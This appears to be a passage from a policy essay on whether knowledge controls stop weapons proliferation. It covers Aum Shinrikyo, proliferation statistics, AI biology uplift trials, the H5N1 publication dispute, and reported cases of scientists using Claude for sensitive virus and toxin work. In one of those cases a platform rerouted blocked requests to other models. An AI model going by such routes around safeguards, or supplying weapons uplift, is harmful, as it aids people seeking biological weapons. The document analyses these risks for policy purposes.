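This mostly concerns a different stage of the work from the Nth Country Experiment, so the two conflict less than they seem to. Dobson and Selden produced a design that experts believed in, whereas Los Alamos had to turn designs into objects that worked. Frank himself agreed with much of what MacKenzie and Spinardi later argued. He told audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer.

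A later country may still need less skill than Los Alamos did, because the Los Alamos staff were doing everything for the first time and in a hurry. Skill is also only one of many requirements. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article in a CIA journal, begins with an incomplete list of them that includes fissile material, processing plants, several kinds of scientist, money, a test site and institutions that can manage a large construction project.

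### Biological programmes with plenty of scientists

The American and Soviet biological weapons programmes had money, staff and access to dangerous organisms, so they are a good test of what else can go wrong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argued that gathering the right information and experts did not guarantee success. A programme also depended on "intangible factors", such as how its managers organised the work and whether scientists could learn from each other. She expanded the argument in a book of the same name, using archives and long interviews with people who had worked in the two programmes. She found that development was slow and expensive, and rarely produced what its sponsors expected, however much they spent.

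Organisation matters this much because a biological weapon takes several kinds of expertise, and the person who can grow an organism may know little about storing or spreading it. In an open laboratory, people deal with this through conversation, visits and complaints. Secrecy discourages all of those and so slows a weapons programme down. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has also argued, according to George Mason University (2024), that knowing the civilian uses of an organism does not easily enable someone to make a weapon from it.

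This is good evidence that problems with skill and management caused delays, but weaker evidence that they prevent biological weapons altogether. Both countries made such weapons. The United States had several in its arsenal before President Nixon ended the programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union later built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The interviewees may also have overstated the difficulty of the work, since people tend to stress how much skill their careers required. Both governments also wanted reliable military weapons that they could store and deliver on command, whereas a terrorist might settle for something much cruder.

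### Aum Shinrikyo's two programmes

Aum Shinrikyo makes a useful comparison because the cult pursued both biological and chemical weapons under the same leader and with the same funds. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank, reconstructed both efforts with the help of key insiders.

| | Biological programme | Chemical programme |
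|---|---|---|
| Lead scientist | Had trained in virology at Kyoto University | Had a master's degree in organic chemistry from the University of Tsukuba |
| Period | 1990 to 1995 | 1993 to 1995 |
| Money | Ample; the cult's assets were worth hundreds of millions of dollars | Ample, including millions for a production plant |
| Result | Several attempted attacks, no known injuries | Two sarin attacks that killed 19 people, but no production on the scale the leader wanted |

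The cult's biological programme seems to have failed mostly because it lacked knowledge. It had five years, enough money and a trained scientist, yet never produced an agent that hurt anyone. Its lead scientist had trained in a neighbouring field, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about civilian expertise. But management made the knowledge gap worse. Colleagues in an ordinary laboratory would have questioned the results, but the cult's leader claimed to be enlightened and its members sometimes murdered dissenters, so few people were in a position to say that the work was failing.

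The cult's chemists knew enough to make sarin in small amounts, and did so within about a year. The cult failed when it tried to move from a laboratory to a factory, partly because its members lacked the knowledge to run a chemical plant, which is a different skill from bench chemistry. Impatience was a large part of the failure, because the leader, Shoko Asahara, demanded enormous quantities before his followers had mastered small ones. The cult also rushed its attack on the Tokyo subway, which it put together in a few days because it expected a police raid. Danzig and colleagues concluded that the cult's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and pay for the weapons programmes but distorted how members developed and judged them.

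A Boing Boing post on the study (2012) concluded that a group can look comically inept, fail repeatedly and still carry out a successful attack because it refuses to give up. Aum's chemical programme did this, and its biological programme might also have improved if the police had not arrested the leaders in 1995.

### What Pakistan and Iraq learned abroad

Both Pakistan and Iraq sent scientists abroad, and both spent heavily on nuclear weapons. Only Pakistan succeeded.

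Pakistan's best-known engineer, Abdul Qadeer Khan, studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven, then worked in the Netherlands for a company that supplied Europe's uranium enrichment project. His degrees made him a good metallurgist, but Pakistan most needed the centrifuge designs and supplier names that he took home from the job in the mid-1970s. Screening by universities would have covered only his studies.

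Pakistan also had on-site help. According to *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009), China supplied a bomb design, enriched uranium and enrichment technology in the 1980s, and Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working. Even so, Pakistan took 18 years to go from launching its weapons programme in 1972 to assembling its first weapon, which Kroenig dates to 1990.

Iraq's programme also had leaders with foreign training. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who ran much of it, had a British doctorate in physics and had worked at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Iraq bought reactors and other equipment from France and Italy. But Israel bombed its main reactor in 1981. Over the next ten years Iraq spent billions of dollars trying several ways of enriching uranium, most of which failed. It still had no bomb when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the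 programme.

Foreign degrees therefore don't explain the difference between the two countries. Pakistan had a proven design, an engineer who had seen a working project from the inside, and foreign specialists who stayed to fix problems. Iraq had well-educated scientists, but they had to find out for themselves which method would work. Iraq also had its plants bombed, while Pakistan did not. Two cases aren't enough to separate these causes, so some political scientists have turned to statistics.

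### What the statistics can show

Three studies found that nuclear help makes nuclear weapons more likely, and a fourth found no clear effect from nuclear power programmes.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examined ordinary civilian cooperation, using more than 2,000 agreements between pairs of countries. Kroenig looked only at "sensitive assistance", his term for helping to design or build a weapon, supplying significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or helping with the plants that make such material. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) studied countries with power reactors. Miller also cites Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's 2014 study of technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

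| Study | Period | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | 1950–2000 | Countries with more or less civilian nuclear cooperation | Recipients were likelier to start a weapons programme and to get the bomb, especially if they faced security threats |
| Kroenig | 1945–2000 | Countries that had or had not received sensitive assistance | Recipients' risk of acquiring the bomb was about eight times as high |
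| Brown and Kaplow | Not limited to one region or bloc | Countries that did or did not receive the agency's aid with the nuclear fuel cycle | Recipients were likelier to seek or acquire nuclear weapons |
| Miller | 1954–2000 | Countries with or without a power reactor running or under construction | About 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, which could easily be chance |

Fuhrmann's doctoral thesis, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, found that states already pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology. Some of the link between help and weapons must therefore exist because governments that want a bomb look for help, rather than because the help led to weapons.

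Kroenig dealt with this in two ways. First, he compared only the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, all of which presumably wanted the bomb. Among these, assistance multiplied the risk by about 4.4 instead of eight. Second, he matched each recipient with a country that had similar wealth, rivals, alliances and so on but had received no such help. By this method, assistance multiplied the risk by more than 13. The first method seems better suited to the problem, because matching can't account for how badly a leader wanted the bomb.

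All these figures are very imprecise, because only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig's standard errors imply that the true multiple among countries with weapons programmes could be from about 1.1 to 17.

His list also shows a difference between earlier and later recipients that is lost in the averages. Four countries first received sensitive help before 1975, and all but Japan had the bomb by 2000. Another eight first received it between 1975 and 1997, and none of them had the bomb by 2000, although North Korea tested one in 2006. Perhaps the later recipients needed more time or faced more pressure to stop, but either way foreign help was far from enough.

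Kroenig's figures are also hard to apply to controls on knowledge, because sensitive assistance came as a package. France, for example, built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design, and trained its scientists. The figures measure the effect of the whole package, so we can't tell from them what the training would have done alone. Kroenig deliberately left out scientific exchanges because he considered them less relevant to a weapon.

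Fuhrmann's study is more directly relevant to education, because it found that even training nuclear scientists made proliferation more likely. But the study relies on cooperation agreements, which are a crude measure of what anyone learned. Miller points out that more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor.

Carrigan may be right that nearly every successful weapons programme relied on citizens who had trained abroad, but that argument leaves out the countries that trained nuclear engineers and never sought a bomb. Miller lists 28 countries that had power reactors running or under construction at some point between 1945 and 2009 without pursuing nuclear weapons. In a typical year, 0.17% of countries with a working power reactor started a weapons programme, against 0.25% of those without one. These percentages are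 based on only about 15 programmes, just one of them in a country with a working power reactor, so the test could easily miss a modest effect.

Miller accepts that a nuclear power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also attracts inspectors and spies and gives a country more to lose from sanctions. Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often damage a developing country's capacity to build weapons. For example, scientists who train abroad may find better jobs there and stay.

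Together, the studies support controls on direct help with enrichment, reprocessing and weapon design much more strongly than they support restrictions on ordinary courses in nuclear science.

### Centrifuges built without much help

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries. He found that more than a few had built centrifuges on their own, which suggests that a lack of foreign knowledge is no longer a serious obstacle to nuclear weapons. According to a Nextgov news report on the study, *Expert* (2014), Kemp counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". He thought many or most developing countries could now find the same resources. In his view, a lack of access to technology stopped holding countries back in the 1970s and 1980s, as their own engineers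 and workshops improved while the technology stayed much the same.

Kemp also found that today's controls would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes, MIT News reported. He concluded that governments should do more to reduce demand for nuclear weapons.

Kemp and Kroenig can both be right, because Kroenig's three successful recipients all began receiving help by 1974, when, according to Kemp, outside technology still mattered. Help can also save years even if a country could eventually manage alone. Those years matter to a government that fears an air strike, and to other governments that want time to negotiate.

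Kemp's finding has limits too. He was writing about a basic centrifuge, and making a bomb takes a large number of them running reliably for a long time. Iraq spent years on centrifuges without producing enough enriched uranium for a weapon. Libya bought centrifuge equipment and a bomb design from Khan's network and was still far from a bomb when it gave up in 2003. Both had money but too few skilled engineers. But most countries that can build centrifuges, including Germany, Japan and Brazil, have chosen not to build a bomb for reasons unrelated to missing knowledge.

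### Different weapons, different obstacles

Lack of knowledge has mostly delayed states that want nuclear weapons rather than stopped them. Industrial strength seems to matter more. In Kroenig's figures, countries above a certain level of industry had about 30 times the risk of acquiring the bomb, a much larger effect than foreign assistance had. Controls on hands-on help can still delay a programme, but a ban on publishing basic designs would have caused little delay after the 1960s.

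The main obstacle for a small group that wants a nuclear weapon is still the material. Decades after the experiment, however, Selden said that a terrorist group might succeed if it were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. A radiological weapon takes much less knowledge because it only scatters radioactive material, so guarding the material matters even more.

Lack of knowledge has probably held back biological weapons programmes most, and the important gap was in practical skill. The two superpowers overcame it with large staffs and many years of work. Aum, with far fewer people and about five years, did not. This gives some support to concerns about training and expert advice, and rather less to concerns mainly about published papers. For chemical weapons, lack of knowledge was a partial obstacle, at least for Aum. Ordinary graduate training was enough to kill people but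 not to produce sarin on a large scale.

The conclusion about biological weapons is uncertain because the evidence about small groups comes mostly from one cult, Aum Shinrikyo. Aum was rich and persistent, but its leader punished people who brought him bad news. A better-run group with the same scientists might have done more.

All this research is also biased, because scholars can study only the programmes they know about. Some groups must have tried, failed early and told nobody, and leaving them out makes these weapons look easier to build than they are. Other people may have wanted such a weapon but never started because they didn't know how, and they appear in no dataset. The history of known programmes therefore probably understates how much a lack of knowledge has stopped people from building these weapons, and scholars can't tell by how much.

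## How much AI adds to what people could already learn

Past biological weapons programmes seem to have lacked practical skill more than anything else, and nearly all of them ended before AI systems were available to help. Researchers run uplift trials to find out whether AI can supply that skill. They give one group an AI model and a similar group something else, usually the internet, then compare how well the two groups do. The main trials all concern biology.

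### Planning on paper

Two trials published in January 2024 found that AI added little. RAND, an American research institute, had small teams plan fictional biological attacks over several weeks. Expert judges saw no significant difference between the plans of teams with a language model and teams with only the internet. OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students written questions about creating a biological threat. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points out of ten higher for accuracy than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher, but either difference could have been due to chance. Both trials tested models from 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

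Anthropic got a different result in 2025 when it asked people without specialist training to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4 (the safety report published with the model), people who had only the internet averaged 25% and people who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%, each give or take about 13 points. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that this result was one reason Anthropic gave the model stricter safeguards, but they also note that earlier trials of this kind had as few as eight to ten participants.

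A high score for a plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out. To test that, researchers need to have beginners attempt the work in a laboratory.

### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, tested how much AI helps novices in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, the largest of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet with all AI tools blocked. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers switched off.

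Each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants received safety training but no other instruction in laboratory work, and nobody told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference closest to significance was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI. Among people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 80% and 62%, and that difference was significant.

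The AI group also tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the evidence, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that very few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

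The trial's main weakness is that few participants completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete them, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%, respectively. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

The trial can still rule out a very large effect. An estimate by Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, used a threshold of ten more science graduates in every 100 being able to make a virus. A rough calculation from the raw counts puts the effect of the 2025 models between ten fewer and seven more completions per 100 people, so those models probably fell short of the threshold, at least for beginners with eight weeks and no teacher.

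### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and found a much larger effect. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems that needed only a computer, and had up to 13 hours for the longest set. The comparison group again had the internet but no AI.

AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate (range 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while expert virologists using the internet scored 22%. Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score.

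This comparison somewhat favors the novices. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Most of the multiple-choice results also come from ten people, who each answered many questions, and some participants had experience testing language models.

On several tests, the AI did better without a human. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices using AI scored 25%. People sometimes overruled a correct answer or failed to ask the right question. The benefit could therefore grow as people get better at using AI, even if the models stay the same.

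On one set of problems, a long virology design exercise, people with AI scored slightly lower than people without it (53% against 58%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because they had given every participant the key scientific paper. If so, much of AI's benefit may come from finding and selecting the right source, which a librarian could also do. But the exercise is weak evidence for this because it had other problems, including some refusals by the models and an instruction that the researchers accidentally left out.

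### Why the two results differ

The two trials used similar models and similar baselines, yet one found a large effect and the other almost none. Part of the reason is that handling delicate cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it than by reading a description. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model.

Beginners also have trouble recognising a wrong answer. In the laboratory trial, the models often made mistakes in a task that required detailed work with genetic sequences. The AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet users but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. In the computer trial, AI users who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time. An expert might have noticed the errors, which is one reason high scores on expert-written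 tests can overstate how much a model helps a beginner.

Scoring also affects how much AI appears to help. A written test gives credit for each correct answer, whereas one bad step can ruin weeks of laboratory work. Suppose, using invented figures, that a project has five steps. Beginners with the internet have a 70% chance of getting each of the first four right, and AI raises this to 90%. The fifth step takes manual skill, and only 10% of people succeed at it, with or without AI. On a written test of the first four steps, the AI users would average 90% and the others 70%. In the laboratory, 6.6% of the AI users would finish the project, compared with 2.4% of the others, or about five people and two people in groups of 77. AI would nearly triple the chance of success, but in a trial of that size the difference would be too small to distinguish from luck.

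The laboratory trial only partly supported the importance of tacit knowledge. Its designers expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it alone. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies pandemic risks, gives a possible explanation in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* He suggests that people call some knowledge tacit only because it involves too many scattered facts for them to keep track of without years of experience, but a language model can keep track of them.

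### The models of late 2026

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and models have improved a lot since. In a later Anthropic trial, people wrote plans for virology work with Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's system card, reports average scores ranging from 27% for the control group to 68% for people who used the model as an agent. Plans written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for plans written with the slightly older Opus 4.6. A plan with four critical failures would still not work, but its author has fewer problems left to solve.

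Progress in legitimate research has been at least as fast. Designing a protein that sticks to a chosen target has usually taken a specialist weeks or months. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude succeeded on 14 of 15 targets. Between 22% and 35% of its designs worked, compared with 10–15% in a typical project.

Anthropic now calls its two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 is for helping people with basic technical training, and CB-2 is for replacing the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, puts both above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

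Anthropic's other statements are less reassuring. It thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities not available anywhere else. If so, Fable 5 fails the substitution test that critics of AI controls propose. But these conclusions come from the company's own assessments, and nobody has published a laboratory trial of beginners using these models to compare with the 2025 trial.

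Version 5.2 of both models came out on 9 November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the biology results from their system card. Teams worked with Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours on one of two research problems, and 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders thought that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. These figures are people's impressions of what would have happened without AI, which people are often bad at judging. In the laboratory trial, the AI group's belief that AI was helping fell over the eight weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

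No team's report scored above three out of ten for feasibility, and the model kept overestimating how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below the second threshold but complained that Anthropic had not said what result would put a model above it. He also doubted that this kind of exercise would detect a dangerous model in advance.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and rated it "High" for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The rating broadly corresponds to Anthropic's first threshold. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the model highly capable in biology but not a distinct step beyond earlier models. SecureBio's testing was independent but depended on OpenAI for access.

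Some of OpenAI's newer tests do not involve human users. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts the results of unpublished experiments and another in which it runs a simulated laboratory. These tests are quick to repeat for each new model, and they will matter more if AI agents start doing the work themselves. They don't measure how much more a person gains from using the model than from using the internet.

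Evidence on chemical weapons is more limited. Anthropic relied on two specialists in chemical weapons defence to assess Mythos Preview. They thought the model would save time but not produce new insights.

### Five cases from real use

Trials measure what people could do with AI, and records of real use give some idea of what they try to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological work. Anthropic believed that no private company had published such evidence before.

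| Research | What Claude did | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity, at a military institute | Nothing on the original grant application; later edited research documents | Blocked the application, but the platform the scientists used began sending such requests to other companies' models |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped to plan studies and analyse data over several weeks | Restricted the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
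| How the family of viruses that includes smallpox disables the immune system | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | None |
| A catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing new variants, with painkillers as a stated goal | Helped to build both | Little |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the design work and wrote progress reports | Little |

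Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. Each project had a plausible peaceful purpose. A study of which genes help a virus evade the immune system, for instance, is useful both for weakening the virus and for keeping it dangerous.

The suspicious behaviour is ambiguous too. The scientists hid their locations, but Anthropic does not offer Claude in their countries, so they would have had to do this to use it for anything. In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins vague, which would make sense for a secret weapons programme but also for a scientist protecting unpublished work. The researchers themselves may not know what their work is for, in which case a company could not discover an intention to build weapons even by reading all their messages. Most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons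 programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

All five cases involved working scientists, most with links to state institutions, whereas the trials mainly tested beginners. The cases do not show that beginners are harmless. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity by users linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, mostly ordinary civilian science. This kind of search will find professionals but miss an amateur working alone.

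The cases are also poor evidence of how much AI added. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that Claude had provided mostly clerical help. In the third case, Claude saved someone a lot of writing on a grant application, but a trained virologist could have written it without AI. None of the five cases involved a Fable or Mythos model. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state scientists want its models for sensitive work, not that an attack is imminent. Outsiders cannot check its account because it withheld the scientists' names and countries. Its main recommendation is access for verified users, which it already offers.

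### Rare people, long projects and actual harm

The people who worry governments most are rare, and researchers cannot recruit them. Active Site's participants were paid volunteers from the Boston area who stopped after eight weeks, whereas Aum Shinrikyo kept trying for five years. A determined attacker might also practise prompting the models, but 40% of Active Site's AI group never used them to check a photograph of their work.

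A trial can also miss an increase in a very small probability. Suppose AI raises a beginner's chance of completing a difficult project from one in 1,000 to one in 200. This fivefold increase could matter a great deal among millions of users, but a trial with 75 people in each group would have about a 64% chance of recording no successes in either. "No significant difference" would then be an accurate report of the result.

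Real projects take longer than any trial and include parts that the trials leave out. Active Site gave its participants an equipped laboratory and materials, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. An attacker would have to obtain everything without attracting attention, and AI might or might not help with that. Götting told Transformer that researchers understand the operational side of an attack less well than the laboratory side. The trials could therefore underestimate how much AI contributes to a whole project, or overestimate how close a beginner is to finishing one.

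No trial measures harm, either. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, whereas researchers can study large numbers of successful and failed cyberattacks. With so few biological attacks, nobody can check whether people who score higher in a trial would be more likely to succeed in an attack.

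### The missing tutor

Both 2026 trials compared AI with the internet, so they can help answer whether a chatbot is more dangerous than a search engine, but not whether it is more dangerous than a course or a teacher. Active Site blocked email and messaging and stopped participants from posting questions on forums, so nobody in either group could ask a human expert for help.

Studies could better test whether governments should treat AI like other sources by adding two groups, one taking a short laboratory course and one with a tutor for a few hours a week. If the tutored group did far better than the AI group, strict controls on the AI's answers would be hard to justify while laboratory training remained unrestricted. The case for special controls would be much stronger if the AI group did as well as the tutored group.

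Some evidence suggests that training currently adds more than AI does. In Righetti's baseline figures, the gap between science graduates and laboratory biologists with doctorates is far larger than any effect AI had in Active Site's laboratory. But that gap is an estimate, not a trial result, and the comparison is between years of training and eight weeks of access to models that are now out of date.

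The internet is also becoming harder to use as a baseline. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and both teams had to block or avoid them. An internet without AI is still the right baseline for measuring what AI as a whole has added since about 2022, but not for measuring what a single new model adds.

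## Whether restricted knowledge stays restricted

A control on knowledge helps only if it keeps the knowledge from people who would misuse it, or delays them long enough to matter. The *Progressive* case ended with a newspaper publishing the secret, but several governments already knew it. A finding that only one or two laboratories have made is a better test of whether controls work, and the best-documented example is a pair of bird flu studies from 2011.

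### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, mostly from birds, so a version that spread easily between people could have caused a deadly pandemic. Fouchier sent a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose team had done similar work, sent one to *Nature*.

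The US government had helped pay for Fouchier's research, and it asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an advisory panel of outside experts, to review both papers. The board had no legal power over publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out. In December it recommended that the journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The government passed this request on, a step that CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called unprecedented. The government also said it was working on a way to get the full details to scientists who needed them.

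Flu researchers agreed early in 2012 to pause such experiments for 60 days, but according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the pause lasted more than eight months. In February, after a meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's in full, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* gives the board's official reasons: the revised papers did not seem to enable immediate misuse, knowing about specific mutations might help health officials spot dangerous strains, and international cooperation on flu depends on sharing information freely.

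Ken Berns, a member of the board, gave a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*. The government had found that it "couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international system for sending the details to people who needed them and no agency would take on the job.

Michael Osterholm, another member, complained in a letter that the March meeting had been "one-sided". According to CTV News, he objected that the board heard how the papers could help to track the virus, but nobody briefed it on whether existing surveillance could catch a dangerous strain in time. The omission was serious because the main benefit claimed for publication depended on the answer. The minority on the board thought existing surveillance could not do this. The health secretary and the director of the National Institutes of Health nevertheless accepted the board's advice in April.

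### A licence to publish

By then the Dutch government had told Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the paper outside the EU. Many Dutch officials wanted to block publication outright but had no legal power to do so, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). They used export control instead. The EU's dual-use list includes highly pathogenic H5 flu viruses, so the government treated the paper as technology for a listed item. Sending it without a licence could have meant up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) describes the licence requirement as the first imposed on a journal paper in Europe.

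On 23 April the government gathered thirty experts at the foreign ministry in The Hague, including Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of both journals. The meeting was not meant to reach conclusions, according to a minister's letter to the Dutch parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012). Fouchier applied for the licence under protest, and the government granted it on 27 April. *Nature* put Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about nine months after the conference in Malta.

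The licence could not have kept the work inside the EU, because *Science* and the American board had received an earlier version of the manuscript in 2011, months before the Dutch government demanded a licence.

The Erasmus Medical Center challenged the demand in court, arguing that the paper fell under the exceptions for public information and basic scientific research. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. The judges found that the paper went beyond known methods, and took *Science*'s interest in it as a sign that it was new. They also held that making an airborne virus was a practical goal, and that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* noted that similar Dutch studies would now need a licence.

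An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in mid-2015 without deciding whether the government had been right. Because Fouchier had applied for a licence and got one, the court found no harm to remedy and held that the lower court should not have heard the case.

In October 2015 a minister told parliament that the appeal court's ruling left the export control system intact, and that researchers still had to check whether they needed a licence before publishing (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2015)). But in an August presentation, *Gain-of-Function Debate*, van der Bruggen (2015) had found a "continuing lack of clarity" about the legal basis for licensing publications. Van der Bruggen's description seems fairer, since the court had left open whether such research counts as basic.

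### What each side learned

Dutch officials learned that they could delay a paper but had no good way to limit who read it. They could refuse the licence, which amounted to censorship, or grant it and let anyone read the full paper. Enemark proposes a third option, a permit to send the full paper to a list of named scientists. The government would also send the paper to diplomats from every country in the Biological Weapons Convention, so that nobody suspected the government of hiding weapons research. This might keep the details from terrorists, but it would give those details to any member government with a secret weapons programme.

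Scientists learned that a government could demand a licence for finished work that they considered basic. Journal editors had resisted cutting the papers, and Bruce Alberts of *Science* said the journal defaulted to full publication because no system existed for getting the details to the people who needed them.

In October 2014 the White House moved American controls to an earlier stage by suspending new grants for experiments of this kind on flu and two other respiratory viruses. The drawback is that this also stops work whose results might have been harmless.

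Officials could protect only the details of the experiment, because Fouchier had already told a conference that it could be done and a second laboratory had done something similar. Fouchier and two colleagues argued that even the methods were already widely available. Enemark replies, much as the US government did in the *Progressive* case, that putting scattered information together itself helps the reader. That is a good reason to think publication added some risk, but nobody had the data to estimate how much.

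### Joint papers with North Korea

Bans on scientific cooperation are harder to check because a conversation or a month in a laboratory may leave no public record, though joint papers do. The Security Council suspended most scientific cooperation with North Korea in 2016. 38 North's *Intangible Transfer of Technology (ITT)*, an analysis of North Korean science based on open sources, found a North Korean researcher who had worked with co-authors from several countries as recently as 2020. The researcher may have been affiliated with two institutes in Italy, and one co-author might have belonged to an Iranian nuclear institute under US sanctions.

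The researcher's email address was also suspicious. Other North Korean scholars used it, and it was the contact address for a North Korean computing agency that shared a fax number with several organisations under sanctions. UN experts have reported that North Korea orders its scholars abroad to send reports home, so even a researcher with no interest in weapons might have to pass on what they learn.

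These cases suggest that some banned cooperation took place, but not how much. A paper from 2020 may describe older work, and the UN allows some cooperation if the host country gets clearance or gives notice. Nobody has counted the projects that universities cancelled or never began because of the ban, so there is no way to calculate a compliance rate.

The ban also came late, ten years after North Korea's first nuclear test. 38 North expects controls on this kind of cooperation to slow the country's weapons programmes, but warns that technology "does not have an expiration date". Its example is Rihab Taha, who earned a doctorate in England on plant diseases and later ran Iraq's biological weapons programme. Once Britain had trained Taha, it could no longer keep that knowledge from her.

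### Leaving data out of AI models

An AI developer, unlike a university, can choose what to leave out of a model's training data. The biological models Evo 2 and ESM3 both did worse on viruses after their developers left out some viral data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that Evo 2, which was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, did poorly at predicting how well variants of human viruses would fare. Later training can restore some of the lost ability. In the commentary *Biodefense Blind Spot*, Nabi (2026) writes that users of Evo 2's predecessor had added viral data back within weeks of its release.

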